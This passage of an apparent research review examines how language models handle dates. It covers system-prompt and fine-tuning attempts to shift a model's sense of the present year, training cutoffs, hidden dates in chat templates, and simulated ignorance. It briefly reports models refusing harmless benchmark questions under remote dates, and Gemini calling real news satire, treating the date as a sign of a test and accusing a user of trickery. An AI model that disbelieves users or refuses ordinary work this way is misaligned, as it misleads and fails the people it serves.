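They compared this with two methods that change the model itself, the SFT with shifted years and weight editing. Weight editing calculates a small change to the parameters of a few layers so that chosen prompts produce chosen answers. The table shows the year each version stated and the year at which its tense switched.

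| Target year | System prompt: stated | System prompt: tense | Shifted SFT: stated | Shifted SFT: tense | Tense edit: stated | Tense edit: tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 | 2022 | 1988 | 2020 | 2023 | 1988 |
| 2005 | 2005 | 2020 | 2005 | 2020 | 2023 | 1999 |
| 2008 | 2008 | 2020 | 2008 | 2020 | 2023 | 2005 |
| 2017 | 2017 | 2020 | 2017 | 2020 | 2022 | 2017 |
| 2029 | 2029 | 2029 | 2030 | 2029 | 2023 | 2029 |
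| 2041 | 2041 | 2024 | 2041 | 2040 | 2023 | 2041 |
| 2058 | 2058 | 2030 | 2058 | 2050 | 2023 | 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223 | 2023 | 2223 | 2022 | 2022 | 2223 |

When the system prompt gives the year as 2058, the model says that the current year is 2058. Yet it is already more likely to continue "In 2030 there" with "is", "are" or "will" than with a past-tense verb, although 2030 would be 28 years in the past. Someone writing in 2058 would use "was", and so would a novelist today who set a story in 2058, so treating the date as fiction would not be expected to produce this mismatch. The output is not a coherent extrapolation, which would at minimum have to keep to its stated date.

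The switch year records only the first crossing, so it leaves out some of the model's behavior. A second measure in the paper, the associative cross-entropy, compares the tense probabilities for every year from 1900 to 2250 with a perfect switch at the target. A perfect match scores 0, and a model that gave both tenses equal probability throughout would score about 0.69 (using natural logarithms). The 2058 prompt scores 0.90. A clean switch 28 years too early would be very unlikely to score that high, since it would get only 28 of the 351 years wrong.

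The score for 2223 is 0.38. If the model had preferred the present or future tense for all 200 years from 2023 to 2222, the score would be at least 0.39, so the model must have gone back to the past tense for some of them. The date in the prompt may therefore have influenced the tense more than the switch year suggests, but not in an orderly way.

On the same measure, the models given SFT with shifted years for targets of 2041 and 2058 have the worst scores, 1.24 and 1.52, even though their switches at 2040 and 2050 look close to those targets. Van Adrichem and colleagues write that the switch falls back to about 2020 for targets farther from the original present. This is true of the earlier targets and 2223, but the table gives 2050 for the target of 2058. Only the model trained for 2029 switched at exactly its target year.

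Editing the tense directly moved the year at which it switches to within six years of all eight targets, with cross-entropies of 0.10 or less. However, the training examples included the desired tense for 80% of the years between the old present and the new one, though in sentences worded differently from the test. The edited models still gave 2022 or 2023 when asked for the year. An edit aimed at the stated year reached all eight targets, but the tense still switched between 2020 and 2023. None of the methods reliably moved the stated year and the tense together.

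### Larger models and other families

All of these attempts used versions of OLMo2-1B, which is very small by current standards. A larger model might make better use of the date it is given, so van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the system prompt test on OLMo2-7B and on post-trained models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 families. The percentages are the shares of the 351 target years that each model got exactly right.

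| Model | Stated year correct | Tense switch correct |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

(In this comparison, the OLMo2-1B model with the special SFT has 94.0% and 2.0%, slightly different from the figures in the paper's main text.)

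Size does not explain the pattern. As Qwen3.5 models get larger, the share of correct switches rises from 0.3% to 36.2%, drops to about 1% for the next two sizes, and then rises to 53.3%. Gemma 3 does best at 4B and gets slightly worse at each larger size. Nobody has yet identified the cause, but differences in post-training are one candidate, since developers differ in how often they include a date in the system prompt during post-training.

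Van Adrichem and colleagues take these results to confirm that prompting cannot reliably shift the tense. That is fair as a statement about reliability, but "fails" is too strong for Qwen3.5 27B, which succeeded for 187 target years (53.3%). Only 126 of the targets are 2025 or earlier, so at least 61 of the successes were for later years. For those years the model both gave the requested year and changed its tense to match, which the 1B model almost never did. In Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3.5 2B, the tense followed the prompt more often than the stated year did, which does not fit a simple picture of a deep associative year and a shallow declarative one. The scoring is also strict, because a switch that is one year off counts as a failure, just like one that is 200 years off.

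The evidence on mechanisms comes only from OLMo2-7B, so it is unknown whether a model like Qwen3.5 27B links year and tense in the same way. The largest models compared have 27 billion parameters, and leading commercial systems may behave differently.

### Other signs of a standpoint

Verb tense is only a narrow sign of the year a model takes to be the present, since a base model can switch tense at 2023 and still give facts that are years older. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked OLMo2 models for the latest instance of 18 recurring things, such as the host city of the most recent Summer Olympics or the most recently elected president of Brazil. The base models gave an answer that was current at their 2023 cutoff for only 4% of the prompts, and a real but older one for 81%. After SFT the models declined to answer 54% of the time, though their answers were more often current (25%). *Set the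 Clock* (2024) had found the same lag in earlier models, which tended to answer from older knowledge even when their training data was recent.

The model also uses tense differently when the prompt names an event without giving the year. The researchers tried 29 such prompts, including "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", about an event in 2026. The past tense dominated for both nearby and distant events, even those after the cutoff. One possible reason is that "During" followed by an event usually introduces something finished. If so, the tense depends on the phrase rather than the event's date, and the clear result for "In [year] there" may depend on the prompt giving the year in digits.

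Models can use a stated present when explicitly asked to. In *Temporal Understanding under Deictic Frame of Reference*, Zhang and Rayz (2025) gave four post-trained models short histories with the names removed and a line such as "Current time: 1905", then asked them to rate how close an event was to the current time, from 0 to 1. The ratings peaked at the stated present and fell on either side, though for some models the decline became more erratic beyond about 50 years. But the histories kept their dates, so a model could do this by subtracting the years. Choosing a tense after "In 2030 there" involves the same comparison, but the smaller models seem to fail when they aren't explicitly asked to make it.

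A model may also use the right date while treating it as fictional. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a forum post by a regular user of Google's Gemini 3, reproduces reasoning that the model generated before answering. The prompt gave the date as February 12, 2026, but the reasoning described this as a sign of a test and called news items from that year satire or an "alternate reality". The final answers were nearly always reasonable. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* describes an earlier case in which the model, without internet access, accused the researcher Andrej Karpathy of trickery when he told it the year. These are anecdotes about one model, and generated reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer. But the dates were real and only a year or two past the end of the training data, and asking the model for the current year would not have revealed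 the problem in the 2026 case.

The largest gap in the evidence on conditioning on the future is that van Adrichem and colleagues did not test what world a model describes, so a model could pass both of their tests for 2058 and still describe a counterfactual present. The attempts to change the date, mostly through a system prompt, all used post-trained models, so they do not show how a base model would continue a newspaper page headed March 2058. A more direct experiment would be to have a model write several paragraphs under such a heading, then check whether the text treats the 2030s as history and includes events from that decade.

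## What changes at the training cutoff

A model can recall many events from before its training cutoff because people wrote about them, but it has to infer later ones. In most experiments, performance declines over months or years rather than dropping sharply at the cutoff, and the decline often begins before the stated date. Future-conditioning prompts a model to continue from where its knowledge ends, so it has no exact starting point.

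### Effective cutoffs

An early measurement came from Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*. For 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited pages, they collected one version per month from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured the model's perplexity on each:

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/n) · Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

A perplexity of 10 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens at every step. The effective cutoff is the month with the lowest average perplexity, calculated without the most extreme pages.

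For models trained on the Pile, a public dataset that includes a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020, the effective cutoff was March 2020. For models trained on RedPajama, it was mid-2019, although the training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. Cheng and colleagues found that more than 80% of the Wikipedia text in that data came from versions older than 2023. Most of it had entered through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, whose 2023 edition contains many Wikipedia texts in versions dating back to 2016. Deduplication programs miss many copies, including some that differ only in spacing. FalconRW's developers excluded Wikipedia's own site from the training data, but the model still predicted versions from around January 2020 best, because other sites carry the same text.

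The best evidence that copies matter comes from Pythia models trained on two versions of the Pile. The original version includes the same copy of Wikipedia three times. In models trained on the version without the repeats, the sharp minimum in March 2020 disappeared and the effective cutoff moved earlier.

An effective cutoff of 2019 means that a model predicts the 2019 wording best, probably because it read that wording most often. The model can still know about 2022. This helps to explain the method's large errors in the comparison by van Adrichem and colleagues. Its estimates were six months early for each of the five models with a 2020 cutoff, but between three and just over five years early for the eight with a 2023 cutoff. The cutoff showed more clearly in news articles, which publishers rarely rewrite. Perplexity on *New York Times* articles rose in early 2020, about when the tested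 models' web data ended.

A model conditioned on a future date may produce outdated text partly because it cannot extrapolate and partly because most of its training text about the subject was already old.

### Questions from the daily news

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts wording, which is different from knowing what happened. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, tested knowledge of events with 31,510 questions that GPT models generated from news articles published between January 2020 and December 2024. One question asks which of four states will be where officials report the second known US case of bird flu in a human by March 2024. A model with a later cutoff may remember the answer, but one with an earlier cutoff has to forecast it.

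The table gives accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score 25%, for the five models with known cutoffs.

| Model | Cutoff | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 76.9% | 77.7% | 74.3% | 69.4% | 61.8% |
| GPT-4 | April 2023 | 70.6% | 70.6% | 66.8% | 56.4% | 51.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | March 2023 | 52.4% | 54.2% | 50.7% | 47.9% | 47.0% |
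| GPT-3.5 | September 2021 | 50.3% | 50.4% | 44.4% | 41.5% | 43.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | July 2024 | 47.9% | 50.7% | 46.8% | 45.2% | 43.3% |

Accuracy starts to fall before the cutoff. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost eight points between 2021 and 2023, on events its training data could have covered. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of text about recent events. They also report that accuracy falls faster after the cutoff in many models, but this holds in only six of the ten comparisons (five models, each with true/false and multiple-choice questions). GPT-4's multiple-choice accuracy fell by 4.2% per year before its cutoff and 18.5% per year after it, but its true/false accuracy fell more slowly after the cutoff than before.

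Every model's performance began to decline faster around September 2021, whatever its own cutoff. Dai and colleagues suspect that training datasets contain more text from before that date. The questions may also have changed. GPT-3.5, whose cutoff is September 2021, filtered most of them for quality, and its ratings may have depended on whether its training data covered the events in question.

Refusals also distort the curves. Mixtral-8x7B's accuracy on true/false questions fell from 57.8% to 36.0%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, because it increasingly refused to answer and the scoring counted each refusal as an error.

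Retrieval improved accuracy, but accuracy still declined over time. The program added five relevant articles published before the outcome to each prompt. Mixtral did better with more recent articles, and its accuracy dropped soon after the article archive ended. Llama-3-8B sometimes did worse with retrieval than without it when the archive ended before the model's own cutoff. Even when given the article containing the answer, models reached only about 90% accuracy, and most still declined over the years. Dai and colleagues conclude that the models' representations of language are out of date, but the same decline would appear if the questions had become harder to answer from their articles.

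Search has improved since then. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), chatbots correctly answered 88.1% of questions about fresh news on average, and the best reached about 95%. Search could help with those questions because someone had already reported the events, but it can't supply an article from 2050.

### Newer models

*FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on 9,000 four-option questions about financial facts, 200 for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. The researchers fitted each model's monthly accuracy with a curve that starts flat at a high level, falls in a straight line, then stays flat at a low level. They took the first month at the low level as the measured boundary, and resampled the questions 1,000 times to see how far it moved.

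| Model | Stated cutoff | Measured boundary | Middle 90% of resamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 2026 | June 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | March to July 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 (reliable knowledge) | February 2025 | July 2024 to April 2025 |

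These boundaries lie close to the stated cutoffs or a few months after them, unlike the effective cutoffs of 2024, which were often years earlier than the stated ones. One reason is that the questions are about new facts, so old copies of a page don't affect the result. Another is that the boundary marks the end of the decline in accuracy. For example, Claude Haiku 5.5 began to lose accuracy in October 2025, eight months before its boundary.

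A different task can give a different cutoff. Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, gave models a date and asked for the market outcome that followed. Each model's cutoff was the last month for which it still claimed to recall the outcome in more than a tenth of samples. Among models that recalled outcomes better than chance, these cutoffs spanned 22 months and were up to eight months earlier than the developers' dates.

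Some apparent cutoffs may be artifacts of the test. *LLMLagBench* scored models' answers to 1,713 news questions on a scale from 0 to 2 and searched for dates at which the average dropped. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 until February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. The paper suggests that such steps reflect separate phases of training. Yet 11 models from nine developers had their first drop in the second half of February 2023, which points to a shared cause, such as the web data or the questions. Post-training also affects how models respond after their last drop. Some declined to answer nearly every question, while Gemma 3 4B declined only 13% and mostly gave wrong answers.

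The main alternative explanation to a loss of knowledge is that newer questions are harder. In *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 49.7% of puzzles that people had posted by 2020 but only 33.9% of the newest ones, and Grok 4.7 dropped from 56.5% to 32.0%. Both models have stated cutoffs of June 2026, late enough to cover the new puzzles, so the cutoff cannot explain the drop. Li and colleagues checked whether difficulty varied in their own questions by giving them to four older Qwen2.5 models, which stayed near chance (25%) throughout. This rules out that the earlier questions were easier to guess, but it is weak evidence on whether the earlier facts were easier to remember, because a model already scoring at chance cannot get much worse.

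The cutoff may hardly matter on tasks that depend less on particular events. Fourteen of 15 models in *ORQA* (2026) did at least as well on professional questions from sources published after their cutoff as on those from earlier sources, although the newest model had only three questions from after its cutoff. *Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?* (2026) had models rank possible drug targets by their chances of reaching clinical trials. On a standard measure of ranking quality, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, scores changed by −0.007 at the cutoff (95% interval −0.035 to 0.021). Some trials may have been public knowledge before they began, which could hide a drop, but leaving out the first year after each cutoff did not reveal one.

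### What a model might be detecting

A model's recall clearly differs for events before and after its training cutoff. Van Adrichem and colleagues and *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) both cite research in which developers trained models to behave differently on dates or news from after the models' cutoff, so a model can use the difference as a cue. A model could sort past from future events by their dates, wording, topics or unfamiliar names, or by how low a probability it assigns to the text, without representing anything like "this has not happened yet".

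Dates in event names are the easiest confound to rule out. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) asked a model about 20 news events, and it placed eight of them after its cutoff. The names of at least three contained a year, as in "2024 Paris Olympics". A fair test would remove the years, or attach the same range of years to events from before and after the cutoff.

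Even without a date, a text's wording and topics can reveal whether it was written after the cutoff. This has been a problem for research on membership inference, which tries to tell whether a text was in a model's training data. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) built classifiers that use only the dates or words in a text, not the language model. *Leak It* (2026) did the same on WikiMIA, a benchmark where the unseen texts are from a later period than the seen ones. Counting words separated the two groups with a score of 0.970, where 0.5 is chance. On a second benchmark without the difference in period, the same method scored 0.646 and a date detector scored 0.556. Any claim that a model recognises text from after its cutoff therefore needs a word-counting classifier as a baseline.

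Comparisons of events before and after the cutoff also need to match the events by topic. For example, researchers could pair an election before the cutoff with one after it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) uses similar pairs to test whether models can tell real things from fictional ones, matching each fictional entity with a real one of the same type, such as a river with a river.

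Unfamiliar names are harder to control for, because a new name is always unfamiliar. The control needs obscure events from before the cutoff and invented events set in the past. If the model places those after its cutoff too, it is detecting unfamiliarity. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a related contrast between newly invented names and names from published fiction, which a model has probably read. Some models do seem to mistake new papers for fake ones. When models checked citations in *HALLMARK* (2026), four of them wrongly flagged genuine papers 35 to 62 percentage points more often if the papers were recent.

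A model could sort some documents into those written before and after its training cutoff by how improbable the text is, as the rise in perplexity on newspaper articles after the cutoff shows. To control for this, researchers can compare texts of equal perplexity, such as clumsy translations of old news and smooth paraphrases of recent news. This can remove too much, because new text is improbable partly because its content is surprising. A model that fails on the matched texts may still have been responding to content in the unmatched ones.

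Researchers can also hold dates, topics and wording constant by giving the same items to models with different cutoffs. News from mid-2025, for example, is past for a model with a January 2026 cutoff but future for one with a January 2025 cutoff. If both models sort it the same way, the text is enough to explain the result. Familiarity also changes with the cutoff, though, so the obscure and invented events are still necessary.

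### Recognising an event and predicting it

A model that passes all of these controls and reliably recognises that an election took place after its cutoff may still be unable to predict the result. Recognising the timing requires an estimate of p(after cutoff | event), while forecasting requires p(outcome | event), which the first probability does not constrain. A model could identify every election after its cutoff and give each candidate the same chance. The model that placed eight events after its cutoff recalled no specific facts about any of them and gave its answers the lowest confidence rating.

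Recognizing that a question concerns events after its cutoff may still change how a model answers. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) gives an example in which Gemini 2.5 Flash recalled exact ratification dates for a question about NATO. For a similar question about an agreement after its cutoff, the model calculated a probability from the usual rate of such events. This change of method is sensible, but testing whether the probabilities are accurate requires comparing them with the outcomes.

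Forecasting ability can also hold steady when recall collapses. In *FinCutBench*, Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol for the quarterly earnings per share of 50 large companies. It was right, within a small margin, for 87.3% of results published before its recall began to decline and 31.3% of those published after its boundary. When it forecast the same figures from information available before each quarter, its average error rose from about 0.14% of the share price in the earlier period to 0.30% in the later one. The error of Qwen2.5-72B, an older control model, rose slightly more, so the later quarters were probably just harder to predict. The prompts also included recent results and the companies' own guidance, so this finding may not apply to a model given only a date.

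## What happens when only the date in the prompt changes

To find out how a date affects a model, a researcher needs to change only the date. This can be difficult because many prompts already contain a date that the user didn't type.

### How today's date gets into a prompt

A chat template is code that developers ship with a model. It turns a conversation into one sequence of tokens for the model to continue, and it often adds a system prompt. Hugging Face's *Writing a chat template*, part of the documentation for a widely used software library, lists a function that inserts the current date. In Meta's example of a Llama 3.1 prompt, the system prompt begins with the lines "Cutting Knowledge Date: December 2023" and "Today Date: 23 July 2024". The current date helps with questions such as how many days remain until Christmas, but it means the same question can produce a different prompt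 every day.

Companies that run models for other people can also add a date to the prompt. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3 through OpenRouter, which gives access to models from many developers. With an empty system prompt and no internet access, the model still gave the date as July 10, 2026. Qwen3's default template contains no date, so the provider must have added one.

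The hidden date can also be wrong. Llama 3.1's template inserts 26 July 2024 unless the caller supplies another date. In the forum thread *Apply chat template function strange behaviour*, a user of a Llama model reports still getting that date in November.

Researchers rarely record the date in the prompt. Zahran and colleagues examined 11 widely used programs and leaderboards for evaluating models, and none fixes the date by default. They also read 16 conference papers that ran models whose templates insert the current date, and found that 13 name the type of GPU but none gives the date. A researcher who tests future-conditioning by typing "It is now 2050" may therefore be sending a prompt that also gives today's date as 26 July 2024.

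### Every date of 2024

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured how much the date in the system prompt affects models' answers to questions that should not depend on it. They added the line "Current date:" followed by a date, and ran nine post-trained models on six datasets for each date of 2024. They also used one of the models, GPT-OSS-120B, to check the questions, and it flagged none whose answer depends on the date.

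The table gives the gap in accuracy between a model's best and worst dates, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Task | Average gap over nine models | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple choice, many subjects | 2.30 | 3.51 |
| GPQA | Multiple choice, advanced science | 3.80 | 6.06 |
| ARC-Challenge | Multiple choice, school science | 1.46 | 2.53 |
| GSM8K | Mathematical word problems | 7.75 | 14.42 |
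| HumanEval | Short computer programs | 4.81 | 7.32 |

On the sixth dataset, a translation test, the gap reached 2.84 points on BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100. The date also changed rankings. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-Next swapped first place on MMLU when the date in the prompt changed from 26 to 27 June 2024, although they were less than a point apart with no date in the prompt.

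These gaps overstate the usual effect of changing the date. Each one compares the highest accuracy across 366 dates with the lowest, so it grows with the number of dates tried. If accuracy varied across dates like normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the expected gap would be about 1.1σ for two dates, 3.1σ for ten and 5.9σ for 366.

The coefficient of variation is a fairer measure, because trying more dates does not systematically raise it:

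CV = standard deviation / mean

For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, the coefficient of variation of accuracy across dates was 0.78%. The model's accuracy is about 67%, so the standard deviation is about 0.5 percentage points, and two dates picked at random would typically differ by about 0.6 points. The best and worst dates differed by 2.11 points.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared this with other changes that should not affect the answers. Varying the batch size, the number of prompts the hardware processes together, gave a CV of 0.61%. Varying the numerical precision gave 0.52%, and varying the type of GPU gave 0.48%. They conclude that the date matters more than any of these, but the difference between the date's 0.78% and the batch size's 0.61% may be chance. The batch size figure comes from only eight settings, and a standard deviation estimated from eight values can easily be off by a quarter.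 Varying the system prompt across six wordings, such as "You are a helpful assistant", also gave 0.78%. Changing the date therefore appears to act like any other small change to a prompt, and these results don't suggest that the model treats the date as information about time.

The answers that changed were mostly ones the model was unsure about. Llama 3.1 8B gave its answer an average probability of 84% on questions where the answer was the same for every date, and 42% on questions where it varied. If two options are nearly tied, almost any change to the prompt can reverse their order.

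The larger gaps on GSM8K have several likely causes. The models write out their solutions, so one different token near the start can lead to different reasoning. They also sampled tokens at random with a fixed seed, and a slight change in the probabilities can change which token the same seed selects. A new seed might have changed the scores just as much, but the paper does not test this. Eight of the nine GSM8K gaps are also exact multiples of 1/132, which suggests that the scores come from 132 questions rather than the full 1,319, and accuracy varies more on a smaller sample.

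Accuracy did not generally rise or fall over the year. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between date and accuracy for all 27 combinations of a model and a multiple-choice dataset. The median was 0.02, where 0 means no trend and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. The same dates also did not consistently help different models. With the same date in the prompt, two models tested on the same dataset were both above or both below their yearly averages 51% of the time, about what chance would give.

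However, individual correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.53. With 366 independent measurements, chance alone would rarely produce a correlation beyond 0.1 in either direction. Scores for nearby dates may not be independent, because those dates share a month, but a few models did get better or worse as the date in the prompt moved through the year, on questions that have nothing to do with time. A trend in one model on one set of questions is therefore weak evidence that the model is reasoning about dates.

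### Individual answers and total scores

Zahran and colleagues removed the randomness of sampling by always taking the most probable token. They ran six post-trained models with 3 to 24 billion parameters on parts of MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval and IFEval, which tests whether an answer obeys instructions such as "use no commas". Each model answered 96 items per benchmark under nine prompt dates from 2024 to 2026.

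Between two of these dates, a median of 6.6% of items flipped from correct to incorrect or the other way. Most of the flips cancelled out, so accuracy changed by a median of only 2.3 points. With 96 items, 6.6% is about six flips. If each flip were equally likely to go either way, the net change would typically be about two items, or 2.1 points, which is close to the observed median. SmolLM3 had far more flips on HumanEval (20.5%), for which the same calculation gives 3.7 points, and its actual average change was 3.5. The date therefore changed which questions the models got right, but there was little sign that it made them better or worse overall.

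In one case, Llama-3.2-3B had to solve x² + 1 = 0 in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. The date was irrelevant to the problem, but when it was 10 February 2025, the model calculated 1² + 1 = 2 and answered that there was no solution. When the date was 12 February, the model correctly calculated 1² + 1 = 0.

Changing the date by one day flipped a median of 4.3% of items, and changing the batch size from 32 to 8 flipped 4.2%. This agrees with the interpretation of the earlier study that date and batch size have about equal effects.

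Zahran and colleagues also tried 1 January 1970 and 1 January 2000, which a computer with a faulty clock might supply. Accuracy changed by −6.2 to +5.2 points, depending on the model and benchmark, which was similar to the effect of random dates from 2024 to 2026. The models did not generally do worse on these questions when the prompt gave a date decades before their training cutoffs.

The noise does have some structure. Zahran and colleagues measured how far each of the 1,096 dates from 2024 to 2026 moved a model's next-token probabilities away from those for a baseline date in mid-2026. For Mistral-24B, the year accounted for 83% to 95% of the variation (on a logarithmic scale). Dates in 2024, the year furthest from the baseline, had the largest effect, 2.4 times that of the median date. The prompts were mathematics problems, coding tasks and the like, so a similar pattern in answers to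 questions about the economy would not by itself show that the model has a sense of elapsed time. For the two Llama models, the month mattered most.

### Refusals at remote dates

Zahran and colleagues also searched between the years 0 and 9999 for dates that lowered the models' scores. They found statistically significant losses in only two models, both from the Llama 3 family, and only at dates far from the present. Llama-3.2-3B lost 18.8 points on MMLU when the date was 25 February 1941 and 20.8 points on IFEval when it was 28 September 1963. Llama-3.1-8B lost 28.1 points on GSM8K when the date was 1 May 1342 and 36.5 points on MMLU when it was 17 January 3846.

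The models mostly lost these points by refusing to answer. When the date was in 3846, 33 of the 36 answers that went from right to wrong contained refusal language. Zahran and colleagues read all 41 such answers from Llama-3.2-3B at two dates in 1963, and 25 were refusals. Most of the refusals were generic, such as "I can't help with that", and only six mentioned the date, the year or the cutoff.

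The smaller model still had much of the knowledge it needed. When the researchers compared the probabilities the model assigned to the answer letters instead of having it write a response, the drop in its MMLU score at the 1941 date shrank from 18.8 to 5.2 points.

A possible explanation is that the Llama templates state a knowledge cutoff of December 2023 directly above the current date, so a current date in 1941 contradicts the line before it. Zahran and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-3B by changing the cutoff line while keeping the damaging date.

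| Cutoff stated in the template | MMLU loss (1941 date) | IFEval loss (1963 date) |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 (original) | 18.8 | 20.8 |
| Line deleted | 7.3 | 3.1 |
| Year 1900 | 0.0 | 5.2 |
| Year 3000 | 7.3 | 12.5 |

The cutoff line matters, since moving the cutoff to 1900 removes the contradiction and most of the loss. But the contradiction can't be the whole explanation, because a cutoff in the year 3000 also comes after the stated present, yet it removes 61% of the MMLU loss and 40% of the IFEval loss. Llama-3.1-8B also refuses when the date is in 3846, which doesn't contradict the cutoff. The other four models have a cutoff line in their templates too, but dates before the cutoff caused no comparable refusals on the benchmarks.

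The exact day also matters. On MMLU, Llama-3.2-3B lost 19.8 points with the date set to 1 July 1963 but only 5.2 with 14 July 1963. Llama-3.1-8B lost nothing with 14 July 1342 or 14 July 3846, on benchmarks where other days in those years caused large drops. Two weeks should make no difference if these models were reasoning about how long ago 1963 was, so it is more likely that certain strings of tokens next to the cutoff line make a refusal more probable, perhaps because they resemble something from post-training. Each figure rests on only 96 items, so the smaller differences could be chance.

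With the day fixed at 14 July, no future year that Zahran and colleagues tried, up to 9999, caused a statistically significant drop in performance in either Llama model on the benchmarks they tested. Conditioning these models on a future year therefore does not by itself stop them from answering timeless questions, but the choice of day might.

### Separating an effect of the date from noise

When Zahran and colleagues asked models the same timeless question under two ordinary dates, the wording of the two answers differed in 38% to 81% of pairs, depending on the model. A model may therefore describe the economy differently when the prompt is dated 2040 instead of 2027 without reasoning about time. The change is evidence of temporal reasoning only if it is larger than this noise and goes in a direction that the date would explain.

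People have already made this mistake. In December 2023, users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* describes a "winter break hypothesis", that the model had learned from people to do less work in December. The developer Rob Lynch tested this by giving GPT-4 Turbo the same coding task with either a May or a December date in the system prompt. According to his results, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, the average answer length was 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, with 477 answers for each and a tiny p-value.

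The argument that followed was mostly about statistics. DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* reports that the researcher Ian Arawjo objected to Lynch's test because the lengths were not normally distributed, and found no difference using another test. TechSpot's *ChatGPT achieves the pinnacle of human intelligence, laziness, and developers are baffled* reports that others had reproduced Lynch's result. But even a perfectly reliable difference would not have supported the hypothesis, because Lynch's 477 answers came from only two prompts, and any two prompts may produce answers of slightly different lengths. He needed to test many dates in every month.

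The same applies to years. In an invented example, a model estimates the probability that most new cars sold this year will be electric. It answers 45% on average under dates in 2030 and 52% under dates in 2035. Within each year, its answers vary by day with a standard deviation of 6 points. With one date per year, the difference would have a standard error of 6 × √2 ≈ 8.5 points, so day-to-day variation alone could easily explain a 7-point change. With 20 dates per year, the standard error falls to 6 × √(2/20) ≈ 1.9 points, and the same change is clearly detectable. The days and months should be the same in both years, since some models are sensitive to the month.

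The experimenter should also predict which direction the answers will move before running the test, and check that intermediate years produce intermediate answers. Requiring this across several questions and models would be safer, given the trends that a few models showed over 2024.

Another control is to run the same dates on questions whose answers do not depend on time. The model should be about as uncertain about these questions as it is about the forecasting questions, because uncertain answers are the ones that flip. Easy school science questions would therefore underestimate the noise. A question about which of two obscure rivers is longer would be a better match. If the model's answer about the rivers also drifts by 7 points between 2030 and 2035, the drift in its answer about cars is probably not a forecast.

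It would also help to test prompts in which the same digits are not a date, for example "Reference number: 2035". A model might give higher percentages just because the number in the prompt is larger, which would look like a prediction of growth.

Before any of this, the researcher has to read the prompt exactly as the model receives it, record any hidden date, and remove or replace it. A hidden date can set a model's declarative year, as it did when Qwen3 answered with the provider's date, so one left in by mistake could interfere with the date under test. The researcher also needs to count refusals separately, because these benchmarks score them as wrong answers.

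## Whether a model can answer from an earlier date

Asking a model to answer as of an earlier date is a useful test of temporal conditioning, because researchers can compare its answers with what people knew at the time. They can't yet check what it writes about the economy of 2040. For example, a researcher might tell a model with a 2024 cutoff that it is 2018 and ask when Tokyo will hold the Olympics. The right answer is 2020, even though the COVID-19 pandemic later delayed the Games until 2021.

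In simulated ignorance, a model has to answer as if it lacked later information that its parameters contain. In true ignorance, the outcome comes after the training data, so the model cannot have seen it. Researchers who test forecasting would like to use simulated ignorance instead, because it would let them use decades of settled questions.

### Facts, word meanings and consequences

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, built three datasets to test this. The first has 675 yes-or-no questions about facts that changed after 1960, such as whether people in India can use TikTok. The second has 303 words that are new or have changed meaning, such as "TikTok", which used to mean the sound of a clock. The third has 689 questions like the one about Tokyo, where an event the question doesn't mention changed the answer.

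The prompt told the model that its memory ended on 31 December of some year, and that it must assume it never learned anything later. For the first and third datasets, success meant that adding this prompt changed the model's answer. For the words, the researchers turned each definition into a vector and calculated how close it was to the old meaning relative to the new one:

s(o) = cos(o, old) / (cos(o, old) + cos(o, new))

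Here o is the model's definition, "old" and "new" are the reference definitions, and cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The prompt counted as successful if adding it increased s.

Averaged over DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o, the success rate was 82.5% for direct facts, 70.0% for word meanings and 19.2% for causally related events. The models could usually hold back a fact when asked about it directly, but they rarely worked out what else would be different without that fact.

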